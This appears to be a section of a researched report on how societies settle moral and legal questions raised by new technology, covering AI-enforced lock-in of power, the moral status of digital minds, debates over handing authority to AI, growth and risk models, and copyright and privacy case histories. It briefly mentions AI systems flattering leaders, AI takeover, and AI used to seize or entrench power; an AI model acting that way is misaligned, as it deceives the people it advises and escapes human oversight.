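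The most durable losses would come from people with enough power to make their own answers to moral questions permanent. In MacAskill's account, a dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in several places. It could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their goals. Rulers would not need all this at the start. They could secure power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, which MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. They would settle any moral question still open when they took power with whatever answer they favoured.

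This process is less certain than its name suggests. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through ten stages is only 35%, although ten doubling stages would last more than ten thousand years. For a good chance of lasting forever, the risk of failure has to shrink from stage to stage. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance of never failing is about 81%. MacAskill suggests the risk might shrink because, for example, rulers might no longer die and new technology might stop bringing surprises. Rivals with comparable weapons, a split among the rulers, or an AI that interpreted its constitution in an unexpected way could break the sequence.

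Sceptics argue that because society has always been changing, the effects of today's choices should fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that society will soon settle; whether it does depends on technologies that nobody has built yet.

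All these mechanisms are much weaker when decisions stay reversible. A decision is reversible only if somebody still wants to change it and has the power to do so, and if changing it can still undo its effects. A formal right to repeal a rule is therefore not enough. In Collingridge's dilemma, people keep the legal power to change a technology but find that changing it has become too expensive.

### Digital minds

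The moral status of digital minds could involve all these mechanisms. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines such minds by traits that outsiders can observe, because it is easier to tell which systems look like *moral patients*, beings whose interests count for their own sake, than which really are. Digital minds in this sense remain largely hypothetical, so societies could in principle work on the question of their moral status before it becomes urgent.

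Developers are already making some of the early decisions, such as what a model learns to say about its own experience and whether it can leave a conversation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its documentation for Claude Opus 4 and has let some models end persistently abusive conversations, as an easy precaution in case their welfare matters.

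If such systems became common, lawmakers would have to make harder decisions about whether a digital mind could own property, refuse a task or choose to be switched off. A right to be switched off would mean little if the owner could reload a saved copy, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the shutdown might have to be permanent. They also point out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

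Owners benefit if nobody makes these decisions, because an AI with no legal claims is cheaper to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to have reasons to train AI systems to prefer servitude, to reject digital rights or to deny that they are sentient, whether or not they are. They compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which breeders have selected for fast growth. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, adds that models might inherit from earlier models the belief that they lack moral standing.

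Companies that sell AI companions have the opposite incentive, since customers may prefer a companion that seems to have feelings. Both incentives undermine the obvious way to find out what an AI wants, which is to ask it. The answer tells people little if a company trained the AI to give it for commercial reasons. After twenty years of such training, society could be in a worse position to settle the question than it was at the start.

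Attributing consciousness to an AI system that lacks it and denying it to one that has it are both serious errors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that the first error could divert resources from humans and animals. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) objects that researchers and policymakers usually treat the first error as the only one worth preventing and never weigh the harm of ignoring a real mind. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that wrongly denying moral status is worse than wrongly granting it, because denial could cause severe and irreversible harm, while the harm from wrongly granting it is more limited.

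Wrongly denying rights to digital minds and wrongly granting them could both be permanent mistakes, and which error is worse depends on the particular right. If a government gave votes to digital minds that turned out to have no experiences, those systems would help decide whether to take the votes away. Some rights could also make it easier for AI to take over.

A simple rule makes this clearer. Let p be the probability that a system matters morally, H the harm of wrongly denying it some protection, and C the cost of wrongly granting that protection. Granting it is the better bet if

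pH > (1 − p)C

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is 99 times C, which might be true of letting a model leave an abusive conversation, a 1% probability is enough. If H and C are equal, as they might be for some political rights, p has to exceed 50%.

Society can therefore adopt reversible protections that impose little burden while p is low, and wait before granting others, without settling the whole question at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has similarly argued for precautions in proportion to the probability of sentience. The rule won't end the dispute, because people disagree about p and H as well as about what to do. But they may still agree on a protection that imposes little burden, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that regulation should not depend on a consensus about which systems are conscious.

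Suppose instead that nobody acts and that opinion takes thirty years to settle. By then, large industries could depend on digital minds that have no claims. Those minds might sincerely endorse their treatment because their designers chose their preferences, which would leave reformers with no complainants to point to. None of this would matter if the systems had no experiences, and it would be much easier to correct if researchers could detect experience without relying on a system's own reports.

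### Whether this is a separate problem

People who study long-run risks already worry about extinction, AI takeover and extreme concentration of power. If unsettled moral questions can cause lasting harm only by leading to one of these, listing the questions as a separate risk counts the same danger twice.

MacAskill describes a mechanism that requires none of the three. Moral views have changed partly because children do not inherit all their parents' opinions. If people can design the minds of their successors, they may pass on the morality of their own time much more faithfully, even without a dictator.

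Imagine a world of fifty prosperous democracies with thousands of competing AI companies. Their systems do what their owners ask. Each company trains its models to share the public's current moral views, because customers dislike being contradicted. The models teach children, advise legislators and write most of what people read. The majority happened to be wrong about digital minds when this began, and now hardly anyone encounters a serious case against the majority view. Humanity survives, no AI seizes control, and power remains widely spread among people, but billions of digital minds may be suffering, with little prospect of change.

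In this scenario, humans hold all the power and digital minds have none. A critic could call that a concentration of power, but by that standard ordinary livestock farming is one too. The usual remedies for concentrated power, such as separating the branches of government or giving more people access to AI, would also do little for minds that nobody regards as having interests.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that faster cultural change could itself make moral views worse. They write that societies have slowly developed cultural "antibodies" against threats such as mass spam and online radicalisation. In the past, ideas spread at human speed, and those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems produce and spread ideas, harmful ones may appear faster than people learn to resist them, and may survive without healthy human communities.

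This is a problem for the hope that opinion will adapt faster when technology spreads faster, because opinion may change sooner but to views that people would have rejected with more experience. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue by analogy with biological evolution and do not measure how quickly societies learn to resist a harmful idea. AI might also help people recognise manipulation.

A more damaging objection is that the gap between technology and moral judgement is only ever a contributing cause. In the world of fifty democracies, the harm comes from a false belief and a technology that preserves it. Delay in settling the moral question explains, at most, why people still held that belief when the technology arrived. The delay mattered only if the same society would have changed its view given another fifty years before it could design minds.

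In many other scenarios, the gap contributes to a more familiar catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI whose values become fixed before anyone realises that economic growth is raising the risk of extinction. People may therefore fail to take the necessary precautions. If extinction follows, the failure to understand the danger in time is one of its causes.

MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, mostly through routes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. But those routes include concentration of power, so we can't tell from his guess how much of the danger from unsettled moral questions is separate from other dangers. The example of the fifty democracies shows only that unsettled questions could cause a loss on their own. They are probably more likely to do harm by making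 several of the other dangers harder to prevent.

### Leaving the questions for later

People could leave hard questions to better-informed successors, or to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts as people intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a strong version of this reply, that only alignment needs attention now. On this view, misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and the other questions wouldn't matter, while aligned superintelligent AI could help to answer them.

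They accept that some problems can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. Nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late, when better advice is available.

But deferral fails if a question has to be answered before the help arrives. Someone might use a moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and the superintelligence that came later would then work for that person. Deferral also fails when a chance to act closes early, as with the bargain between the United States and China. Preparation can also take a long time, because treaties take years to negotiate and officials who stay in charge need enough background to judge the advice they receive.

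People may also ignore good advice. Leaders already choose many human advisers for their loyalty, and could prefer an AI that flatters them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work to begin now on who will have access to advanced AI and how it should advise people.

The moral status of digital minds is an especially difficult question to leave to AI, because the AI would be judging systems like itself after its developer had shaped what it says on the subject. Better reasoning by the AI would not remove this problem unless people could check the reasoning or find independent evidence.

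The most ambitious form of waiting is the *long reflection*, an idea associated with MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then put off irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while it worked out what it ought to value. On a smaller scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an agreement not to send settlement missions beyond the Solar System for a time, or to send them only with wide approval.

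If a long reflection worked, it would matter much less that people settle moral questions slowly, because nothing final would happen while they deliberated. But everyone would have to hold back, including those who could gain most by moving first, possibly for far longer than any modern treaty has lasted. An authority strong enough to enforce the pause might entrench itself. Some questions also couldn't wait. People would keep using AI during the reflection, so they would need at least a provisional policy on digital minds from the start.

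In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far people should defer to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, insisting on human control leads to more deaths.

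Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

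The stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Amodei's distinction is clear in his examples but less clear for an AI that decides who receives an organ transplant or a welfare payment, because completing that task also means exercising authority over people. Amodei also observed that all the AI companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work. Customers could therefore decide much of the question by what they buy, one task at a time, before any legislature votes on it.

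Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the AI industry expect AI to sideline humans and no longer treat this as a choice. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that these insiders consider the outcome inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball disagrees. He argued that if they had known five or ten years ago what AI could do today, they would have predicted much more joblessness and loss of human control than has occurred. This is some evidence that handing authority to AI takes longer than building it, but it does not show how much authority people will eventually hand over.

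### The case against hurrying, and against slowing down

Settling open questions quickly also carries a risk, because a hasty answer can last. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball (2026) expects much of AI policy to come out of overlapping emergencies, as each new capability sets off an urgent effort to use it for defence before malicious actors can exploit it. Rules written this way may reflect the particular emergency that prompted them.

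MacAskill warns that even a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms could lead to more thorough lock-in later. People who are sure of their values may think it reckless to leave a question open, in case someone worse decides it. The early American consensus in favour of clearing forests shows how widely and confidently people can hold a mistaken view.

Provisional rules are a partial answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could be temporary, or could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Rules that expire make it easier to correct mistakes, but businesses come to depend on temporary rules too. Each expiry also returns a question to the legislature, so a society that made all its rules temporary would have more questions to settle every year.

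The other response is to slow technology down, which could prolong existing dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how the speed of technological development affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. As Goff (2025) explains, the paper distinguishes *state risk*, which continues as long as society stays at a given level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. The danger of nuclear war is mostly a state risk, while a dangerous experiment poses a transition risk.

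A simplified calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a society makes the same set of inventions ten times as fast, and so takes a tenth of the time:

| Type of risk | Risk per year | Years exposed | Total risk, if small |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk | unchanged | one-tenth | one-tenth |
| Transition risk, proportional to speed | 10 times | one-tenth | unchanged |
| Transition risk, proportional to speed squared | 100 times | one-tenth | 10 times |

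Another reason to keep growing is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still lower the total risk, because society reaches the safer period sooner. They conclude that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration itself adds enough danger.

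The last row of the table is such a case. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), they accept that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. There may then be a best speed, beyond which going faster is more dangerous. But that speed is never zero while any state risk remains, so their model does not support stopping technology permanently.

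Moral questions may form a backlog once they arrive faster than a society can settle them. A society that could settle ten questions spread over a century may leave most of them unanswered if all ten arrive in one decade.

The growth model also leaves out some relevant losses. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Under this definition, a prosperous world with a lasting moral error could count as a success. The Kuznets curve also assumes that people recognise a danger and can coordinate against it, which might not happen if moral questions are settled slowly.

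If risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of technological progress, uneven progress is riskier than steady progress. Suppose yearly risk equals the square of speed. Ten years at a steady speed of 1 give a total risk of 10. Nine years at half that speed, followed by one year at 5.5, produce the same amount of technology but a total risk of 32.5. A slowdown followed by a rapid catch-up could therefore be worse than no slowdown. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting an intelligence explosion earlier if that would spread it over a longer period and lower its peak speed, although an earlier start would leave governments less time to prepare.

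## Case history: copyright from the phonograph to generative AI

Copyright is a good test of whether open questions accumulate, because statutes and court rulings have dates. *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* (Rosenblatt and Singer, 2026) measures how long American law took to adjust to six technologies that changed how people hear music. Its method avoids the weakest part of Ogburn's because it doesn't require an opinion about when the law *should* have changed.

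### Six technologies

Rosenblatt and Singer measure the time from when a technology becomes a mass medium for music, which may be long after its invention, to when the law on it is settled. Edison recorded sound in 1877, but they count the phonograph from 1901, when manufacturers began producing cylinders and discs in volume. They date legal settlement to the last significant statute or court decision on the technology, and they do not count failed bills.

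| Technology | Became a mass medium | Last significant legal event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1901 (volume manufacturing) | 1971 (Sound Recording Act) | 70 |
| Radio | 1924 (national networks) | 1995 (Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act) | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966 (cassettes) | 1984 (*Sony v. Universal*) | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999 (Napster) | 2011 (*Capitol v. MP3Tunes*) | 12 |
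| Interactive streaming | 2001 (first licensed services) | 2018 (Music Modernization Act) | 17 |
| User-generated content | 2005 (YouTube) | 2013 (*Viacom v. YouTube*) | 8 |

Going by these dates, legal settlement has become much faster. It has taken at least eight years but less than twenty for every technology since radio. The last column mostly falls, whereas it should rise if the lag between technology and law were growing.

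### Seventy years for the phonograph

In 1901 American copyright protected printed music but not recordings, so a company could copy and sell a rival's records without infringing federal copyright. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the song it played, because a copy had to be something people could see and read, so makers of piano rolls owed composers nothing. Congress had already begun hearings, and in 1909 it gave composers a royalty, set by statute, on mechanical reproductions of their work.

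Recordings themselves still had no copyright, and more than a dozen bills to create one failed. Some opponents thought performing a song took too little creativity to deserve protection. Others thought state law was enough, or that the Constitution did not allow such a copyright. Supporters disagreed about whether the record company or the performer should own the right, and whether it should cover radio play. The musicians' union feared that a royalty fixed by law would weaken its members' bargaining position, while broadcasters and jukebox makers did not want to pay at all. A congressional committee reported in 1940 that "thought has not yet become crystallized on this subject", and the Copyright Office also used the word "crystallized" in 1961.

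The deadlock ended mostly because the parties' interests changed. Bootleg albums spread in the late 1960s, and record companies wanted a single federal law against them instead of fifty state ones. A 1961 international convention also made royalties from abroad possible if the United States protected recordings too. Broadcasters dropped their opposition once the proposed right covered copying and selling records but not playing them on air. Congress passed the law in 1971, and it applied only to recordings made after it took effect in 1972.

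The main question stayed much the same for decades while competing interests blocked every answer, so the delay had little to do with the speed of invention. The same is true of radio. American AM and FM stations still pay nothing to performers or record companies for the recordings they play, which is rare elsewhere. Rosenblatt and Singer explain this partly by geography. The recording industry is concentrated in four states, while most of the country's roughly 15,000 radio stations belong to small and medium-sized businesses spread across every state, so more members of Congress hear from broadcasters. A faster legislature might not have resolved either dispute sooner.

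### From Napster to YouTube

Napster, which launched in June 1999, let people copy music files directly from one another's computers. Its server held only an index of who had which song. Record companies sued that December. They had to prove *secondary liability*, meaning that Napster was responsible for its users' copying. A federal appeals court ruled against the company in February 2001, and Napster shut down that year.

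Other developers then did away with the central index that had lost Napster the case. Grokster, for example, spread its index across users' computers, so that no central server recorded who was copying what. Some companies also moved to places where American courts could not easily reach them. Grokster operated from the Caribbean island of Nevis, and Kazaa belonged to a company in Vanuatu. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a company that deliberately encourages its users to infringe copyright can be liable, even if its software also has lawful uses. Most of the remaining networks closed, although LimeWire continued until 2010 and later agreed to pay record companies $105 million.

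The last ruling on Rosenblatt and Singer's list for digital files concerned a different practice. In 2011 a judge found that a service could let customers store their own music online without taking a separate licence. He relied on the *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (DMCA), which Congress had passed in 1998, before Napster existed. The Act protects an online service from liability for infringing material that its users post, on certain conditions. The service must remove material when copyright owners complain, close the accounts of repeat infringers, and act when it learns of an infringement itself. It does not have to search for infringements. (Section 230, which protects websites more broadly, does not cover copyright.)

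YouTube opened to the public in 2005 and had an estimated 50 million users by late 2006. Many of them uploaded clips they had no right to share. Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued in 2007. YouTube had a system for handling complaints, so much of the case concerned what it knew. Anyone running such a site would realise that some of its videos were unlawful, but it was unclear whether YouTube could lose the Act's protection for this general awareness or only for knowing about particular videos. A trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010, an appeals court sent the case back in 2012, and the judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013. Courts now require knowledge of specific infringements before a site loses the protection.

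YouTube's eight years look quick partly because Congress had written the relevant statute seven years before the site opened. This supports Dickinson's view that existing law often covers a new technology, with judges working out the details. But it also means that the legal question predates YouTube. In 1995, courts were already considering whether online services were liable for their users' infringements. Measured from then, the question took eighteen years to reach the YouTube ruling, and the disputes over Napster, Grokster and YouTube were all part of it.

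### Whether the questions piled up

By Rosenblatt and Singer's dates, the copyright questions raised by four of the six technologies were still unsettled when the next disruptive medium arrived. Questions about the phonograph were open when radio became a mass medium, about radio when cassettes did, about digital files when streaming began, and about streaming when YouTube launched. Rosenblatt and Singer did not make this count, but it follows from their dates.

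Overlap was therefore common, but it did not increase steadily:

| Year | Number open | Technologies still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3 | Phonograph, radio, home taping |
| 1990 | 1 | Radio |
| 2008 | 3 | Digital files, streaming, user-generated content |
| 2020 | 0 | None |

The backlog first reached three in 1966, sixty-five years after the phonograph became a mass medium. It later rose from zero to three in the six years after Napster's launch. Each peak lasted only five or six years.

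Averages test more directly whether settlement kept pace. In the 98 years from 1901 to 1999, three technologies arrived, and each stayed unsettled for an average of 53 years. In the 22 years from 1999 to 2021, when generative AI music services for consumers began to appear, three arrived and stayed unsettled for an average of about 12 years. Arrivals became about 4.5 times as frequent, and settlement about 4.3 times as fast. By Little's law, the average number unsettled at any one time barely changed, from 1.62 in the earlier period to 1.68 in the later one.

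Six cases are too few to support so close a match. Ending the later period in 2018, when the last of the six was settled, raises its average to 1.95. Still, new media in music began arriving several times as often, and going by these dates, the law sped up almost in proportion.

The dates also do not show new technologies arriving at a steadily increasing pace. The intervals between the six technologies were 23, 42, 33, 2 and 4 years, and then 16 years passed before the AI music services. Rosenblatt and Singer suggest that the arrival of the internet may have been exceptional, and that later inventions built on it without being as disruptive.

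These results depend on leaving out the compact disc, which reached the American market in 1983. Rosenblatt and Singer exclude it because it raised no significant new question of copyright law. Electronics companies with stakes in the record business developed it, and it sold in the same shops as records and tapes. If we count it as a seventh technology, with a 1992 law on digital recording as its last legal event, five of the seven were unsettled when the next one arrived, because home taping was not settled until 1984. The number unsettled in 1990 rises from one to two, while the numbers for 1970, 2008 and 2020 stay the same. The 33-year gap before Napster also splits into gaps of 17 and 16 years, each about as long as the gap between YouTube and AI music.

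### When copyright owners moved on

Settlement times fell only partly because courts and legislatures became faster. Rosenblatt and Singer found that copyright owners often stopped pressing for new laws once their revenue moved to a newer technology. Some copyright questions therefore dissolved, in this report's terms, without being answered.

A federal study around 1980 found that a fifth of Americans taped music at home, and the record industry's revenue had fallen by a fifth in 1979 after inflation. In 1982, record companies backed bills to legalize home taping in return for a levy on blank tapes and a charge on tape recorders of up to 25% of the wholesale price. The electronics industry defeated the bills.

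In the ruling that marks the end of the dispute, *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could use a video recorder to record a television programme to watch later. The law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, then heard the case again after Justice O'Connor had second thoughts. The number of video recorders in the United States had grown from about 800,000 at the time of the trial to about 10 million when the case first came before the Court. Collingridge would have recognised the difficulty of ruling against a machine already in millions of homes, although this history does not establish that the number changed O'Connor's vote.

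By analogy, the decision covered taping a song from the radio. It did not settle whether people could tape their own records to play in the car. Copying a friend's album remained unlawful but practically impossible to prevent. Then listeners turned to compact discs, which overtook cassettes in revenue in 1990, so record companies had little reason to keep fighting about tape.

Something similar happened to file-sharing. Courts had ruled services like Napster unlawful, but people kept finding other ways to share files. Spotify arrived in the United States in 2011, and over the next five years revenue from streaming rose more than fivefold while revenue from downloads fell by almost half. Unauthorised copying continued, but the industry worried about it less. The earlier rulings had helped, because companies that wanted to offer popular music knew they needed licences. Rosenblatt and Singer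 stress that existing law gave copyright owners enough leverage to make Spotify and YouTube negotiate.

The dispute with YouTube remains unresolved because the business that caused it continues. Record companies complain of a "value gap", meaning that YouTube's regular service pays them much less than Spotify does, since YouTube can offer whatever its users upload until somebody objects. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that court decisions had tilted the balance towards online services. Bills requiring these services to do more to block infringing uploads failed in 2021 and 2022, as did a 2023 attempt to revive one. Copyright owners then turned most of their attention to generative AI.

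This resembles the model of limited attention, where new questions compete with older ones for the same capacity. The copyright owners had turned to something more urgent without winning or giving up their argument about YouTube. The table still dates settlement to 2013 because failed bills do not count.

Moving on may keep the backlog of legal questions small, but it leaves some of them unanswered. It also depends on a newer, more profitable technology arriving. If faster technological change brings replacements sooner, commercial disputes like these could fade more quickly. That would help less with a question such as workplace surveillance, where the people who object cannot move their income to a different product.

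### How far to trust the dates

Rosenblatt and Singer caution against drawing conclusions from so few cases. All six come from one industry and mainly one country, and the two chose technologies that had already caused trouble. Like Ogburn's list, theirs cannot show how often the law accommodates an invention without a dispute. The recording industry also has lawyers, lobbyists and a clear financial interest in getting answers. Disputes in which the injured people are poor or unorganised might take longer.

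The start dates involve judgement too. Streaming starts in 2001, but the early services had few customers. Counting from Spotify's American launch in 2011 would reduce streaming's settlement time from seventeen years to seven.

A more serious problem is that nobody can recognise the last legal event until long afterwards. A researcher in 1920 who applied the same rule to the phonograph might have chosen the 1909 law on composers' royalties and reported a settlement time of eight years, the same as the figure for YouTube today. Recent cases may look short only because their later events have not happened yet.

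One such event may already have happened to digital files. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, in which record companies had sued the internet provider Cox over customers who shared music illegally. There were more than 160,000 reported infringements, according to the summary in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox because the company had neither induced infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, as SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains.

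Appeals courts had used a broader test for more than fifty years, including in the Napster case, under which someone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it could be liable. Ochoa reads the majority opinion as apparently rejecting that test. Even so, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following the DMCA's rules for extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*). But a change in the test for liability surely matters to file-sharing, and Rosenblatt and Singer do not count it. If it counts, the dispute over digital files took 27 years to settle instead of twelve.

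Radio's end date is also open to challenge. The 1995 law dealt with digital broadcasts, and Rosenblatt and Singer treat the question as settled because so much listening later moved to services that pay royalties. Bills to make AM and FM stations pay are still before Congress, so on a stricter view the question has been open for 102 years.

Changing just these two end dates leaves the number of open disputes at three in 1970 and one in 1990, but raises it to four in 2008 and two in 2020. The backlog still rises and falls, but the later peak and low point are both higher than the earlier ones. The finding that the backlog has not grown therefore depends on fairly generous decisions about when a dispute ended.

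Europe's experience adds further doubt. The European Union first addressed the value gap in a 2019 directive, which member states finished writing into national law only in 2024. Settlement for user-generated content therefore took 14 or 19 years, depending on which date is used, compared with eight in the United States. Europe also reached a different answer, requiring services like YouTube to seek licences for copyrighted material that their users upload.

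Finally, the study covers only legal settlement. A court could declare Napster unlawful without persuading its users that they had done anything wrong, and the dates in the table don't reflect public opinion.

### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By spring 2026, copyright owners had filed more than 90 lawsuits against generative AI companies, according to Rosenblatt and Singer. The central question is whether a developer may copy books, articles, songs or pictures to train a model without permission.

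In the United States, developers rely on *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges consider, among other things, why the defendant copied a work and how the copying affects the market for the original. Developers argue that training transforms the material into something new, and copyright owners reply that the resulting models compete with them. Because fair use depends on the facts of each case, a developer can win one without establishing that training is generally lawful. In May 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that some training might qualify as fair use and some might not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

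Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025, on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that Anthropic had unlawfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that unlicensed training would be unlawful in many other circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if none of them closely copies the originals.

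Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the amount was too small. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books and reports that authors or publishers had made claims for about 91% of them. It is the largest known copyright recovery. But a settlement binds only the parties and sets no legal precedent, so it did not decide whether other developers need permission to train on books they obtain lawfully.

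The first ruling by an American appeals court came in a lawsuit that Thomson Reuters filed in 2020 against Ross Intelligence for training a legal search engine on headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from its Westlaw database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough to have copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, argues that the judges cared less about the training itself than about its purpose of building a competitor to Westlaw.

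Copyright owners can use that reasoning against developers whose chatbots compete with newspapers or books, but Ross's product found existing court opinions and did not write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

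The ruling came five years too late to matter to Ross. A small company that cannot pay for years of litigation may have to close before a court decides whether it broke the law, while a large developer can keep training and selling models as it waits. A later ruling may not reverse the effects of the delay in either case.

The most closely watched case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. It combines about a dozen lawsuits, including those that the Authors Guild and The New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including publishers, libraries, actors' and writers' unions, and technology companies. He had not ruled by mid-November.

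The case against OpenAI involves 10.8 million works that publishers say are theirs, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). OpenAI argues that copying articles for training was transformative and that its models rarely repeat them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But a low rate of copying in the output does not settle whether OpenAI was allowed to copy the articles for training. The publishers also object to a chatbot looking up their articles while it answers a question, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), and a judge could forbid this even while allowing training.

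In the EU, the same 2019 directive that dealt with YouTube lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Legislators agreed to this exception more than three years before ChatGPT's release, and lawyers dispute how far it covers generative AI. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

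In December 2024, the British government proposed allowing AI training on copyrighted works unless their owners opted out. Musicians, writers and many members of the House of Lords objected. The data law Parliament passed in 2025 required ministers to report on the subject but did not change copyright rules.

Two European courts then considered whether an AI model can be a copy of the works it was trained on, a question much like the one about piano rolls. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week later, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics, finding that its models had memorised the lyrics and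 that the numbers inside a model could therefore contain a copy. The rulings may be compatible, since the judges reached different conclusions about what each model had retained. But courts are still working out what counts as a copy, 117 years after Congress dealt with the piano roll.

If copyright disputes over generative AI were settled as quickly as those over YouTube, the last significant American ruling or statute would come in about 2030. At the average pace of the three internet technologies, it would come in about 2035. Rosenblatt and Singer expect the next disruptive music technology to be some way off, so copyright owners may have nothing newer to move on to. In that case, courts, legislators and licensing deals would have to settle the disputes. If AI speeds up invention as much as some forecasters expect, a newer technology could displace the disputes before they are settled.

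As of December 2026, no American appeals court has decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The harm from a flood of competing works and the use of articles that a chatbot looks up also remain contested. Copyright does not protect style, so even a complete victory for the publishers would not address some people's main complaint. An illustrator, for example, may object more to a machine that can imitate their style for almost nothing than to the copying of particular drawings.

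## Case history: privacy and speech on the internet

Copyright owners usually dropped a dispute because they could earn more from a newer technology. People who object to surveillance or online abuse rarely have a similar reason to stop objecting, so privacy and speech are a harder test of whether societies can settle the questions that technology raises.

### Privacy before the internet

Police use information about people to catch criminals, and advertising that relies on it pays for free services. But others can use knowledge of where a person goes and whom they talk to in order to embarrass, manipulate or arrest them. The dilemma is how much others should be allowed to find out and keep without the person's permission.

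In 1888 Kodak began selling a camera simple enough for amateurs. Two years later the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in the Harvard Law Review about "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" and argued that courts should recognise a right to privacy. New York's highest court refused in 1902, in the case of a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without her consent. The state legislature overrode the decision a year later. In 1905 Georgia's supreme court became the first to accept a general right to privacy, seventeen years after the Kodak went on sale.

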